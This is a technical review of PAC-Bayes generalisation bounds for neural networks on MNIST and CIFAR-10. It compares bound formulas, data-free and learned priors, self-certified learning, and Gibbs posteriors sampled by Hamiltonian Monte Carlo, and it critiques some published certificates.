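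Later work has complicated the link between flatness and low error. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and CIFAR10, then measured the size of the low-loss region around each network, always using the training loss on the small data set. The networks trained on more data had smaller regions and much better test accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat solutions can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. Neither result contradicts a PAC-Bayes bound, which guarantees a low error when the low-loss region near the prior is large but does not imply a high error when the region is small.

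Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the outgoing weights then tolerate only a tenth as much noise. Most measures of flatness therefore change although the error does not. A PAC-Bayes bound also changes, because it compares the distribution of noisy weights with a prior fixed in advance, but it remains valid.

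### Why would SGD find such regions?

The bound shows that a large region of good weights exists near the SGD solution, but Dziugaite and Roy left open why SGD ends up there. The simplest explanation, known as the volume hypothesis, is that such regions take up most of the space of weights that fit the data, so almost any fitting method would land in one.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on networks whose weights are all −1 or +1. They estimated the test accuracy of a typical network among all those that label every training image correctly. For their basic design and 30 MNIST training images, a typical network had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient descent shrank in most of their comparisons as the data grew,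 which suggests that volume accounts for more of the success on larger data sets. But a gap of 13.5 points remained at 600 images, which is about 1% of the number Dziugaite and Roy used.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely a randomly initialised network is to behave like a given trained one. This probability was lower for networks that had overfitted. That agrees with the random-label control, where networks that memorised the labels were also far less probable under the prior.

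Another possible explanation is the step size. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes work on "minima stability", which shows that gradient descent with large steps can settle at minima whose flatness depends on the step size. This is at best a partial answer, since the same paper notes that a bound covering every minimum of a given flatness is vacuous unless the minima are flat enough. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that the structure they found might appear only when the best possible error rate is close to zero. Their experiments are consistent with this, since MNIST meets that condition and random labels do not, but they tested no cases in between.

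## How much tighter have the bounds become with data-free priors?

Dziugaite and Roy used a data-free prior, centred on random starting weights that did not depend on the training images. Later work has tried to lower the certificates by using better training objectives and reducing the KL divergence, but the gains have been modest. For fully connected networks on MNIST with all ten digits, the certificate was 31.55% in 2021 and 31.5% in 2025, and a 2020 paper had already reported lower figures. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate from 2025 is about 74%, while random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

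### Formulas closer to the kl inverse

Training by gradient descent is easiest with an explicit formula for the bound. Write q for the training error and c, as before, for the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Dziugaite and Roy trained on q + √(c/2), which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the classic bound. It comes from an inequality of the form

kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)² / (2v), for p above q,

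with v = 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues put v = p instead, which is smaller whenever the risk is below 25%. Solving for p gives their quadratic bound, (√(q + c/2) + √(c/2))².

They also trained on the lambda bound,

L(Q) ≤ q/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)),

which holds for every λ between 0 and 2 at once, so one can choose λ after seeing the data. At the best λ it equals the quadratic bound exactly, so it is no tighter. Its advantage lies in training. With λ fixed, it is a plain weighted sum of the training loss and the KL divergence, and a single draw of the weights gives an unbiased gradient, which the quadratic objective lacks. Training on the lambda bound alternates between improving Q and resetting λ.

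García-Pérez and colleagues added two formulas in 2025. One uses v = p(1−q), which makes it tighter than the quadratic bound everywhere:

L(Q) ≤ (√(q + (1−q)c/2) + √((1−q)c/2))².

The other is q + c + √(2qc). At zero training error it gives c, which is almost exact, while the quadratic bound gives 2c. The table compares the formulas in four cases. The second case is typical of ten-class MNIST and the third of CIFAR-10.

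| q | c | Exact inverse | Classic | Quadratic | 2025, with v = p(1−q) | 2025, q + c + √(2qc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 11% | 0.115 | 31.3% | 35.0% | 42.1% | 39.4% | 38.4% |
| 58.7% | 0.051 | 73.5% | 74.7% | 88.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| 80% | 0.010 | 85.2% | 87.1% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 93.6% |

The formula q + c + √(2qc) is the tightest when both the training error q and c are small. It is tighter than the classic bound only if √c + √(2q) is below 0.707, which is impossible once q reaches 25%. The formula with v = p(1−q) is the tightest at high training errors, and also at moderate ones if c is small. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the classic bound is the tightest over the largest range of values. The quadratic bound is never the tightest.

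### Why the training objective still matters

In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the quadratic and lambda objectives gave tighter certificates on ten-class MNIST than the classic bound, although by that table the classic bound should be the best objective there. García-Pérez and colleagues explain why the closest bound need not be the best objective. The gradient of each of these bounds is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training loss and the KL divergence. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the direction of a training step, so a formula with a poor value can still guide training well.

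García-Pérez and colleagues compute the exact ratio from the derivative of the kl inverse, which needs only a numerical value of p, not a formula for the inverse. Germain and colleagues had done this for linear classifiers in 2009, but later work on neural networks seems to have overlooked it.

A second mismatch is in the loss. Training uses the cross-entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, whereas the certificate is for the error rate. In one run the rescaled cross-entropy was 0.058 and the error rate 0.207. At those values, the exact gradient of the cross-entropy bound gives the KL divergence more than twice as much weight, relative to the loss, as the gradient of an error-rate bound would. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the two losses are almost proportional, so they multiply the cross-entropy by a running estimate of their ratio. They also tried multiplying the KL term by a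 tuned constant.

They tested all this on fully connected three-layer networks with 600 units per hidden layer. The table gives the certificates for the error rate on ten-class MNIST.

| Training | Quadratic | q + c + √(2qc) | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cross-entropy | 42.5% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Corrected for the error rate | 34.5% | 32.9% | 32.5% |
| With a tuned constant on the KL term | 31.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

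Once the constant is tuned, the choice of formula makes no difference. The authors had predicted this, since a constant can correct the ratio of the weights in any of the objectives. The better formulas need less tuning. The 42.5% in the first row also makes the improvement look larger than it is, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published 31.55% in 2021.

### Ten-class MNIST

Huang, Touati and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, had reported lower certificates with a prior centred on the random starting weights. Some of their posteriors, marked "flow" in the table, let the weights vary together.

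 A flow is an invertible function that turns independent random numbers into dependent ones.

| Work | Network | Posterior | Test error of the Gibbs predictor | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Independent weights | 6.7% | 23.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Flow | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Convolutional (LeNet-5) | Independent weights | 2.3% | 10.8% |
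| Huang and colleagues | Convolutional (LeNet-5) | Flow | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Fully connected | Independent weights | 9.2% | 31.55% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Convolutional | Independent weights | 5.1% | 21.65% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | Fully connected, three layers | Independent weights | not reported | 31.5% |

These figures are not comparable with the 16.1% from 2017, which came from a task with two classes. Guessing is wrong 50% of the time with two classes and 90% of the time with ten, and mistaking a 2 for a 3 is an error only when the digits are separate classes. The first row shows how much the number of classes matters. Huang and colleagues followed Dziugaite and Roy's method, apart from the initial SGD stage, for a network of the same shape, and the certificate rose from 16.1% to 23.8%.

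The later certificates are higher than those of 2020, and the scale of the loss is a likely reason. Huang and colleagues divided the cross-entropy by log 10, about 2.3, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divided it by 11.5. Dividing by 11.5 gives the loss a fifth as much weight relative to the KL divergence, and the correction that helped in 2025 has the opposite effect. The networks also differ in depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss scale. Results in this area depend heavily on tuning. When Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce the tight bounds reported in a 2019 preprint, an early version of the quadratic-bound work, they got no lower than about 40% with a Gaussian prior.

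### CIFAR-10

Tight bounds are much harder to get on CIFAR-10, where Pitas found only vacuous ones in 2019, even with two classes. García-Pérez and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with the exact gradient, corrected for the error rate, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

| Layers | Weights | Upper limit on training error | KL divergence / n | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
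| 4 | 9,946 | 58.7% | 0.051 | 73.8% |
| 4 | 315,722 | 57.6% | 0.077 | 75.8% |
| 5 | 12,266 | 60.1% | 0.056 | 75.6% |

Only the network with 315,722 weights has more weights than there are training images (50,000). Larger models gave vacuous bounds with a KL divergence of zero, meaning that Q stayed at the prior and the network learned nothing.

The choice of objective did matter here. For the five-layer network, both the quadratic objective and q + c + √(2qc) left the certificate above 90%. Judging by the formulas, the likely reason is that both lack the factor 1−q. An untrained network misclassifies about 90% of the images, and at that error rate the missing factor makes both objectives weight a small KL divergence about three times too heavily. Moving away from the prior therefore does little to lower either objective.

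These bounds can be the first non-vacuous ones on CIFAR-10 only for uncompressed neural networks with data-free priors. García-Pérez and colleagues describe them more broadly as the first, to their knowledge, for neural networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 in 2021, using priors trained on part of the data. García-Pérez and colleagues set such priors aside in their 2025 paper because, they argue, using them on a task this hard amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets. They also do not discuss compression, though Zhou and colleagues had pruned trained networks in 2019 and derived PAC-Bayes guarantees for the smaller versions.

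### Why the divergence grows with the number of weights

The KL divergence is a sum over weights, and every weight that has to be more precise than the prior adds to it. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) computes a simple baseline that shows how the bound grows with the number of weights. The prior gives every weight a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior gives every weight the same noise, set to the highest level that lowers accuracy by at most 3%. This level was 0.048 for five MNIST networks, so each weight added log(1/0.048) − ½, or about 2.5, to the KL divergence, whether or not the weight mattered. The bound rose from 148% with 101,770 weights to 947% with 4.2 million.

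Most of this growth comes from treating all weights alike. Dziugaite and Roy gave each weight its own noise, and their KL divergence grew far more slowly than the number of weights, but some growth remains. Suppose a hidden unit takes a weighted sum of d inputs of size about 1. Weights that keep their prior distribution, with standard deviation σ, add noise to this sum with standard deviation σ√d, which is 1.2 for σ = 0.05 and d = 600. A wider layer needs a smaller σ to keep this noise down. Moving a useful weight by a given distance then adds more to the KL divergence, since this term is the squared distance divided by 2σ².

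### Removing the effect of scale

Part of the KL divergence reflects only the scale of the weights, which in a ReLU network can change without changing any prediction. For example, if both weights in f(x) = v·relu(ux) have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, their KL divergence from a standard normal prior is 4.6. Multiplying u by ten and dividing v by ten raises it to 54.1.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. The bound still applies because it holds for all posteriors at once, and a rescaled Q is another posterior with the same risk. Their algorithm adjusts one hidden unit's factor at a time, and they prove that it converges to the unique best solution when the prior is centred on zero.

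The tests used MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The divergence typically fell to a quarter of its original value and the bound to half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. However, the original bounds were loose. On MNIST the prior had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior 0.03, so each weight added about 3 to the divergence. With 1.5 million weights, the classic bound is then near 640%, and half of that is still vacuous. Rescaling a layer has the same effect as changing the prior's width for that layer, so methods that already tune the prior's width would probably gain less.

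In principle, one could go further and compare the distributions over functions that P and Q produce, instead of the distributions over weights. The divergence between the function distributions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions, but nobody knows how to compute it for a real network.

### A dimension-free certificate that does not hold

Vashishtha reports certificates of 8.8% to 16.1% for six MNIST networks, with a penalty that does not depend on the number of weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over data distributions. Training a network on each data distribution turns this prior into a distribution over weights, and the same construction gives the posterior. Passing two distributions through the same procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between posterior and prior over weights is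 at most their divergence over data distributions.

That step is correct, but the next one is not. The proof replaces the divergence over data distributions with one computed after dividing the input space into 256 cells. This division can only lower the divergence, so the result is no longer an upper bound on the divergence over weights. The full divergence is infinite for the paper's smooth base distribution, because the posterior puts positive probability on the exact training examples and the prior puts none there.

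The problem also shows in the reported numbers, where each certificate equals the training error plus 8.7 percentage points, from the linear classifier to the network with 4.2 million weights. A penalty that doesn't depend on the labels would be the same for random labels, which large networks can memorise. With a single cell, only the confidence term of the penalty remains. Dziugaite and Roy's network trained on random labels, which had a training error of 0.7%, would then get a certificate of about 1.6%, although its error on new images was 50.8%.

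### Posteriors with dependent weights

A diagonal Gaussian draws every weight independently, so it cannot capture how some weights can change together without harming the network's performance. Huang and colleagues introduce this dependence efficiently by drawing a matrix of independent normal numbers, scaling each entry, then mixing the rows with one matrix and the columns with another. The resulting distribution is still Gaussian, and its KL divergence has a formula. Their nonlinear version, the Kronecker flow, replaces the two mixing matrices with invertible functions.

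For the fully connected network, the linear version lowered the certificate from 23.8% to 21.7%, and the flow lowered it to 20.4%. For LeNet-5 the gain was less than one percentage point. The flow's figures are less certain because its KL divergence has no formula and must be estimated by sampling. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the error of that estimate but do not state whether their certificates include it. With 150,000 draws, their inequality would require an error allowance of roughly 5,000 for the fully connected network if some weights keep their prior spread. That allowance is as large as the divergence itself. The actual sampling error is probably far smaller, so a sharper inequality might justify the flow's figures.

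Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) take a theoretical approach to the same goal in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They fit the shape of a Gaussian posterior to how sensitive the network's output is to each weight.

### Can better-matched priors change the picture?

García-Pérez and colleagues consider it "very unlikely" that PAC-Bayes, in its current state, will explain why deep networks work so well. They argue that the KL term grows with the number of weights, while far fewer directions matter to a trained network, and that this gap widens with depth. They add that future research may change this by developing architectures that suit PAC-Bayes better and certificates designed for particular architectures.

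The MNIST results partly support that hope. Replacing a fully connected network with LeNet-5 lowered the certificate from 23.8% to 10.8%, far more than any change of formula or posterior did. A convolutional architecture encodes knowledge about images before training, much as a well-matched prior would. But the test error fell proportionally more, from 6.7% to 2.3%, so the certificate went from 3.6 to 4.7 times the test error.

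The results are less encouraging on CIFAR-10, where the certified Gibbs predictors have training errors close to 60%, while the ordinary network of Rouchouse and colleagues misclassifies 14% of new images. A tighter formula cannot close that gap, because the KL penalty keeps Q so close to the prior that the predictor is poor. A data-free prior would have to put far more probability near good networks before the bound could be informative about the networks people use.

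## Does a prior learned from data give more than a test set would?

A prior trained on part of the data can bring a certificate to within about one percentage point of the test error on MNIST. But in the best-known experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, testing one fixed network on the held-out examples would have given a tighter bound with much less work.

### Training the prior on part of the data

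The PAC-Bayes theorem requires only that the prior P be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. One can therefore train P on one part of the training set and compute the bound on the rest. The posterior Q may still depend on all the data.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train an ordinary network on half of the data and centre a Gaussian prior P on its weights. They start the posterior Q at P and train it on all the data by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. The certificate counts only the examples not used to train the prior, both in the training error and in n. Most of the learning happens while training the prior, so the KL divergence between Q and P is small. For their fully connected MNIST network, it was about 60 with a learned prior and about 8,300 with a random one.

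Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor introduced this method in 2007 for support vector machines and found much tighter bounds than with generic priors. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed the idea further in 2012.

### Training the prior on all the data

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, avoided the split. Their prior may depend on every training example, but only weakly on each one. A training method is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). With such a prior, the theorem still holds if the right-hand side becomes

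(KL(Q‖P) + log(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the added terms are about 0.006 at ε = 0.1 but 0.5 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the risk bound is therefore about 40% even with no training errors, so ε must be very small, which limits how much the prior can learn from the data.

One exact draw from a Gibbs posterior would be private enough, but nobody can make one for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent with added noise, which approaches the Gibbs posterior in the long run. They proved that a prior close to a private one is sufficient, but they could not measure how close theirs was, so their bounds assume it was close enough. On MNIST, predictors with test errors of 12%, 7% and 6% had bounds of 21%, 35% and 65%. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) applies the same approach to a training method that, in effect, tunes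 the prior on the training data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the data partly to avoid needing privacy arguments.

### Can a learned prior beat every fixed one?

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a prior learned from part of the data can give a tighter bound than an ideal fixed prior, even though splitting leaves fewer examples for the bound. The paper compared learned priors with the "oracle" prior, which is the average of the posteriors that a training method would produce over all possible training sets. The oracle prior can't be computed because it depends on the unknown source of the data. For bounds that are a weighted sum of the training error and the KL divergence, it gives the lowest value on average of any prior chosen without seeing the sample.

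Their counterexample is a linear classifier with a few useful inputs and many noisy ones. Training passes once through 100 examples, with a step size of 1/t for example t. Early examples therefore leave far more noise in the final weights than late ones, and the first 24 contribute about 98% of the variance of that noise. The oracle prior cannot include this noise, and its bound is above 100%. The best prior that uses the first 24 examples includes most of it, and its bound, computed on the other 76, is about 15%.

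Neural networks trained by SGD behave somewhat similarly. When Dziugaite and colleagues started two runs on the same examples, the final weights were much closer together than they otherwise would have been. They then trained a fully connected MNIST network by minimising a bound. With a prior centred on random weights, the test error was 11.6% and the bound 30.3%. With a prior trained on 70% of the data, the test error fell to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best bound was about 23% and the test error about 20%, while ordinary training gave a test error of 16%.

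The 30.3% came from an attempt to reproduce *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), the preprint that Huang and colleagues also had trouble reproducing. The preprint reported 2.3% with the same kind of prior, but Dziugaite and colleagues could not match that figure even after corresponding with its authors.

### Self-certified learning

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to compute a reasonably tight certificate for it, so that it would need no test set. On MNIST, their certificate for a fully connected network was 2.79%, and the Gibbs predictor's test error was 2.02%. For a convolutional network, the certificate was 1.55% and the test error 1.04%.

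These certificates appear to be slightly too low. They fit the PAC-Bayes-kl formula, with the training errors and KL terms printed beside them, only if n is the size of the whole training set (60,000 images for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10). With a learned prior, the theorem requires n to count only the images that were not used to learn the prior. The table therefore includes certificates recalculated with the smaller n. Its last column gives the Chernoff bound, at 97.5% confidence, for the network at the centre of the prior, tested on the same held-out images. The error on those images was not published, so the calculation assumes that it equals the test error.

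| Network | Images used for the prior | Test error, centre of the prior | Test error, Gibbs predictor | Published certificate | Recalculated certificate | Chernoff bound, centre of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% | 3.1% | 2.25% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% | 1.7% | 1.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 35,000 | 21.7% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 27.7% | 22.6% |
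| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 35,000 | 15.9% | 15.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 35,000 | 14.9% | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 15.7% |

All rows use the quadratic objective. The classic objective gave a lower certificate for the 15-layer network, 16.7% as published and 17.6% when recalculated, which is still above the Chernoff bound. That network has about 13 million weights. Its certificate is a large improvement on *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, whose preliminary CIFAR-10 certificates were three times the test error.

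### Is this a test set in another form?

García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 the posteriors of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues hardly differ from their priors and perform no better. They therefore left learned priors out of their own 2025 paper.

The fully connected MNIST network illustrates the objection. Its published KL/n is 0.001, and its test error was 2.02% both before and after the posterior was trained. The network at the centre of the prior was already fixed before the other 30,000 images came into use, so an ordinary Chernoff bound applies to it:

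kl⁻¹( 0.0202 | log(1/0.025)/30,000 ) = 0.0225.

This takes one pass through 30,000 images, instead of the 150,000 weight draws behind the certificate.

The certificate is higher for three reasons. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound contains log(2√n/δ), or 9.5, even when Q equals P, while the Chernoff bound contains only log(1/δ), or 3.7. The KL divergence adds about 60 to the 9.5, and the sampling allowance raises the training error by about 0.0012. A learned prior can therefore give a lower bound than a test set only if training the posterior improves the predictor enough to offset these increases.

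### What the posterior gains from the extra data

The main argument for self-certified learning is that the examples used to compute the bound also help to train the predictor, which test examples cannot do. In these experiments, the bound examples helped little, and the Gibbs predictor improved on the centre of the prior by at most 0.3 percentage points in the table.

Larger gains were possible, but they came with much worse certificates. With half of the CIFAR-10 data used to learn the prior, the lambda objective lowered the test error of the 9-layer network from 25.2% to 23.1%. The published certificate was 37.3%, while the Chernoff bound for the centre of the prior would have been about 26%. On MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also weakened the KL penalty during training so that the posterior of the convolutional network could move further from the prior. Its test error fell from 1.04%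 to 1.01%, but its certificate rose from 1.55% to 2.96%.

Ordinary training makes better use of the extra examples because no KL penalty keeps the weights close to the prior. The same fully connected network trained normally on 96% of the MNIST training images had a test error of 1.52%, compared with 2.02% for the Gibbs predictor. For the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 14.1% and 14.6%. But an ordinary network trained on all the data has no risk certificate, so someone with no test set has to choose between a slightly better predictor and one with a certificate.

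### Choosing settings by the certificate

Choosing settings such as the learning rate and the width of the prior normally requires a validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate instead. They trained a convolutional network more than 600 times on a tenth of the MNIST training images, varying six settings, and compared each certificate with the error on the full test set. The two were clearly correlated, most tightly at low error rates, where the choice of settings matters most. The correlation was weaker for the network at the mean of the posterior, to which the certificate does not apply. Certificates also tracked test error across fully connected networks of different depths and widths.

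This shows that the certificate can replace a validation set, but a held-out error rate can too. When the KL term is tiny, the certificate is essentially the error rate on images the prior has not seen, plus a margin, so we would expect it to follow the test error. In both cases, the guarantee still holds after selection. Choosing among 600 networks changes log(1/δ) to log(600/δ) in the Chernoff bound, which raises it from 2.25% to 2.4% in the MNIST example. That is still below the published certificate of 2.79%, which includes no correction for the search.

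### Do small data sets gain most?

Setting aside a test set does little harm when there are 60,000 images, but with a few hundred examples it takes away data needed for training, and a small test set gives a loose bound. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* compares self-certified networks with ordinary networks evaluated on a test set, using four data sets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples with up to 98% of the examples removed at random. The ordinary networks were tested on 10% of the remaining data. The self-certified networks used all the remaining data for training and certification, with the share for the prior chosen between 50% and 80% to give the best certificate. Their certificates were competitive with the test-set bounds throughout and tighter once at least 75% of the data was removed.

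Part of this advantage comes from the sizes of the samples used to compute the bounds. A quarter of the smaller data set Spambase is 1,150 examples, which leaves 115 for testing, whereas a certificate with 60% of the data in the prior uses 460. Suppose that the observed error rate is 10% in every case:

| Bound, with 96.5% confidence or more | Examples in the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff, small test set | 115 | 18.7% |
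| PAC-Bayes-kl, with zero KL divergence and no sampling error | 460 | 16.2% |
| Chernoff, larger test set | 460 | 14.0% |

The certificate is tighter than the bound from the small test set but not the bound from the larger one. A larger test set would leave less data for training, which could raise the error rate, so the table doesn't show which approach is better overall. The paper notes that its conclusions may depend on the share of data held out, although results were similar when that share was 20%.

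Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, made a more controlled comparison on tasks of classifying points on a line, with only 30 or 60 examples per task. For each type of bound, they trained a separate neural network on 80,000 random tasks to act as the learning algorithm, so that no bound was disadvantaged by an unsuitable algorithm. Given a training set, this network produced a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a linear classifier on learned features. The error of such a classifier has an exact formula, so the comparison needed no allowance for sampling error. They varied the share of data used for the prior, or for training in the case of the test-set bounds, from 0 to 80%.

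The exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest overall. The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 40% of the data for the prior and were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. However, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which nearly all neural-network certificates use, was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds tested.

With one error in 18 held-out examples and 90% confidence, the binomial bound is 20.0% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 34.7% even when the KL divergence is zero, and its log(2√n) term accounts for the whole difference from the Chernoff bound.

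Foong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a better formula could tighten the bound. Many PAC-Bayes bounds come from one general theorem in which another convex function can replace the binary kl. On average, no bound from this theorem can be lower than the PAC-Bayes-kl expression with the log(2√n) term removed. When Q equals P, that expression is the Chernoff bound, so these bounds cannot match the binomial bound in that case. Langford asked in 2002 whether the expression is itself a valid bound, and the question is still open.

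The small-data argument for PAC-Bayes is stronger for the predictor than for the bound. At the 40% split, the test-set learner's true error was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes learner, which could use all the examples. The PAC-Bayes guarantee was somewhat weaker on these tiny data sets. The tasks were one-dimensional and synthetic, and Foong and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to realistic data.

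### Explaining low error instead of certifying it

Dziugaite and colleagues defend learned priors as a way to explain why the error is low, which a test result cannot do. A PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior depends on how far the weights move when the remaining data are added to training, so it connects low error to the stability of the training method. If the aim is only the tightest bound, they recommend using most of any extra data to train a better classifier and a small part to test it.

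This explains only part of the low error, because the network at the centre of the prior is already accurate. When the prior is learned from 70% of the data, a small KL divergence shows that the last 30% did not cause overfitting, but not why training on the first 70% produced a network that works on new images. Dziugaite and Roy set out to answer that question in 2017, using a prior that was not learned from data.

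## How much does a Gaussian posterior lose, and can a better one be sampled?

On small MNIST networks, replacing a trained Gaussian posterior with samples from the Gibbs posterior, the theoretically best one, lowered the certificate by 3 to 6 percentage points. The Gibbs posterior has a simple formula, but existing samplers only approximate it, so the lower certificates depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

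### The posterior that minimises the bound

Minimising the lambda bound over Q with λ fixed means minimising

βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), with β = nλ.

Here L̂ is the loss used in training, which is usually a form of cross-entropy. Now define

Q\*(w) = P(w) · exp(−βL̂(w)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−βL̂(w)) over w drawn from P.

This is the Gibbs posterior. Taking the logarithm of Q\*/P and averaging over any other posterior Q gives

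βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q\*) − log Z.

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖Q\*) is zero only when Q equals Q\*, so the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser. If the prior is uniform over two networks with training losses of 2% and 6%, then with n = 100 and λ = 1 the Gibbs posterior gives them probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%. At β = 0 the Gibbs posterior equals the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the networks with the lowest training loss. Physicists call β the inverse temperature.

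The identity also implies that, at λ = 1, the lambda bound for a Gaussian posterior G exceeds the lowest possible value by 2·KL(G‖Q\*)/n. Computing this excess requires Z, as does computing the divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior, which is −βL̂(Q\*) − log Z.

Z is an average over all the weights, and drawing networks from the prior does not help estimate it. For a small MNIST network discussed below, a low estimate of KL(Q\*‖P) is about 470, so only roughly one in 10²⁰⁰ draws from the prior contributes noticeably to Z. Drawing from Q\* directly is also impossible in practice, because the loss depends on all the weights jointly and they cannot be drawn one at a time from known distributions.

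### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and thermodynamic integration

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids Z by moving from one weight vector to the next with a rule that needs only ratios of probabilities, in which Z cancels. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, used a version that treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. The particle's potential energy is βL̂(w) − log P(w), so more probable networks have lower energy. Each step gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for a while using the slope of the loss, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that depends on how much the total energy changed. This accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation.

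The method needs gradients, so Ujváry and colleagues sampled with the cross-entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, in place of the error rate. Q\* is therefore optimal for the cross-entropy bound but not necessarily for the error rate, which the final certificates bound. At each temperature they ran four chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 50 steps of each. Each step took between 50 and 750 gradient calculations on the full training set, so the four chains needed between 1 and 15 million in total. The usual certificate for a Gaussian needs 150,000 passes through the data and no gradients.

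To find Z, they used thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics. Let Q_γ be the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ. The derivative of −log Z with respect to γ is the average training loss under Q_γ, so

−log Z = the integral of L̂(Q_γ) over γ from 0 to β.

This replaces one average that is impractical to estimate with a series of ordinary ones, but it requires running new chains at each temperature. On a plot of the average training loss against γ, KL(Q\*‖P) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height.

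The curve never rises, so adding up rectangles whose height is the loss at the left end of each interval always overestimates the area. Ujváry and colleagues used the trapezium rule, which joins the points with straight lines. This rule is guaranteed to overestimate the area only if the curve is convex. Their proof of convexity reverses an inequality, and the curve need not be convex. Suppose one network in a million has zero loss and all the others share the same positive loss. The average loss then stays almost flat at first and drops steeply later, so the straight lines can run below the curve.

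### How much the certificates improved

The comparison used small, fully connected networks. The network for telling odd digits from even ones had 15,742 weights, fewer than the 60,000 training images. The network for the full ten-class task had 118,282 weights, and the network for a third task, which used images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, had 43,018. The prior was Gaussian and did not depend on the data, λ was 1, and all certificates are for 95% confidence.

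| Task | Posterior | Training error | Test error | KL/n | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST | Gaussian | 9.6% | 9.3% | 0.0105 | 16.4% |
| Two-class MNIST | Gibbs | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.0195 | 10.8% |
| MNIST, 14 × 14 pixels | Gaussian | 13.9% | 13.1% | 0.0140 | 23.8% |
| MNIST, 14 × 14 pixels | Gibbs | 7.0% | 7.2% | 0.0381 | 18.6% |
| Full MNIST | Gaussian | 12.4% | 12.0% | 0.0196 | 20.7% |
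| Full MNIST | Gibbs | 6.5% | 6.9% | 0.0334 | 17.6% |

The Gibbs posterior moved further from the prior than the Gaussian did, but it made about half as many errors. It also benefited more from additional data. When the training set grew from 30,000 to 60,000 images, the two-class certificate for the Gibbs posterior fell from 13.4% to 10.8%, while the Gaussian's rose slightly, from 16.0% to 16.4%.

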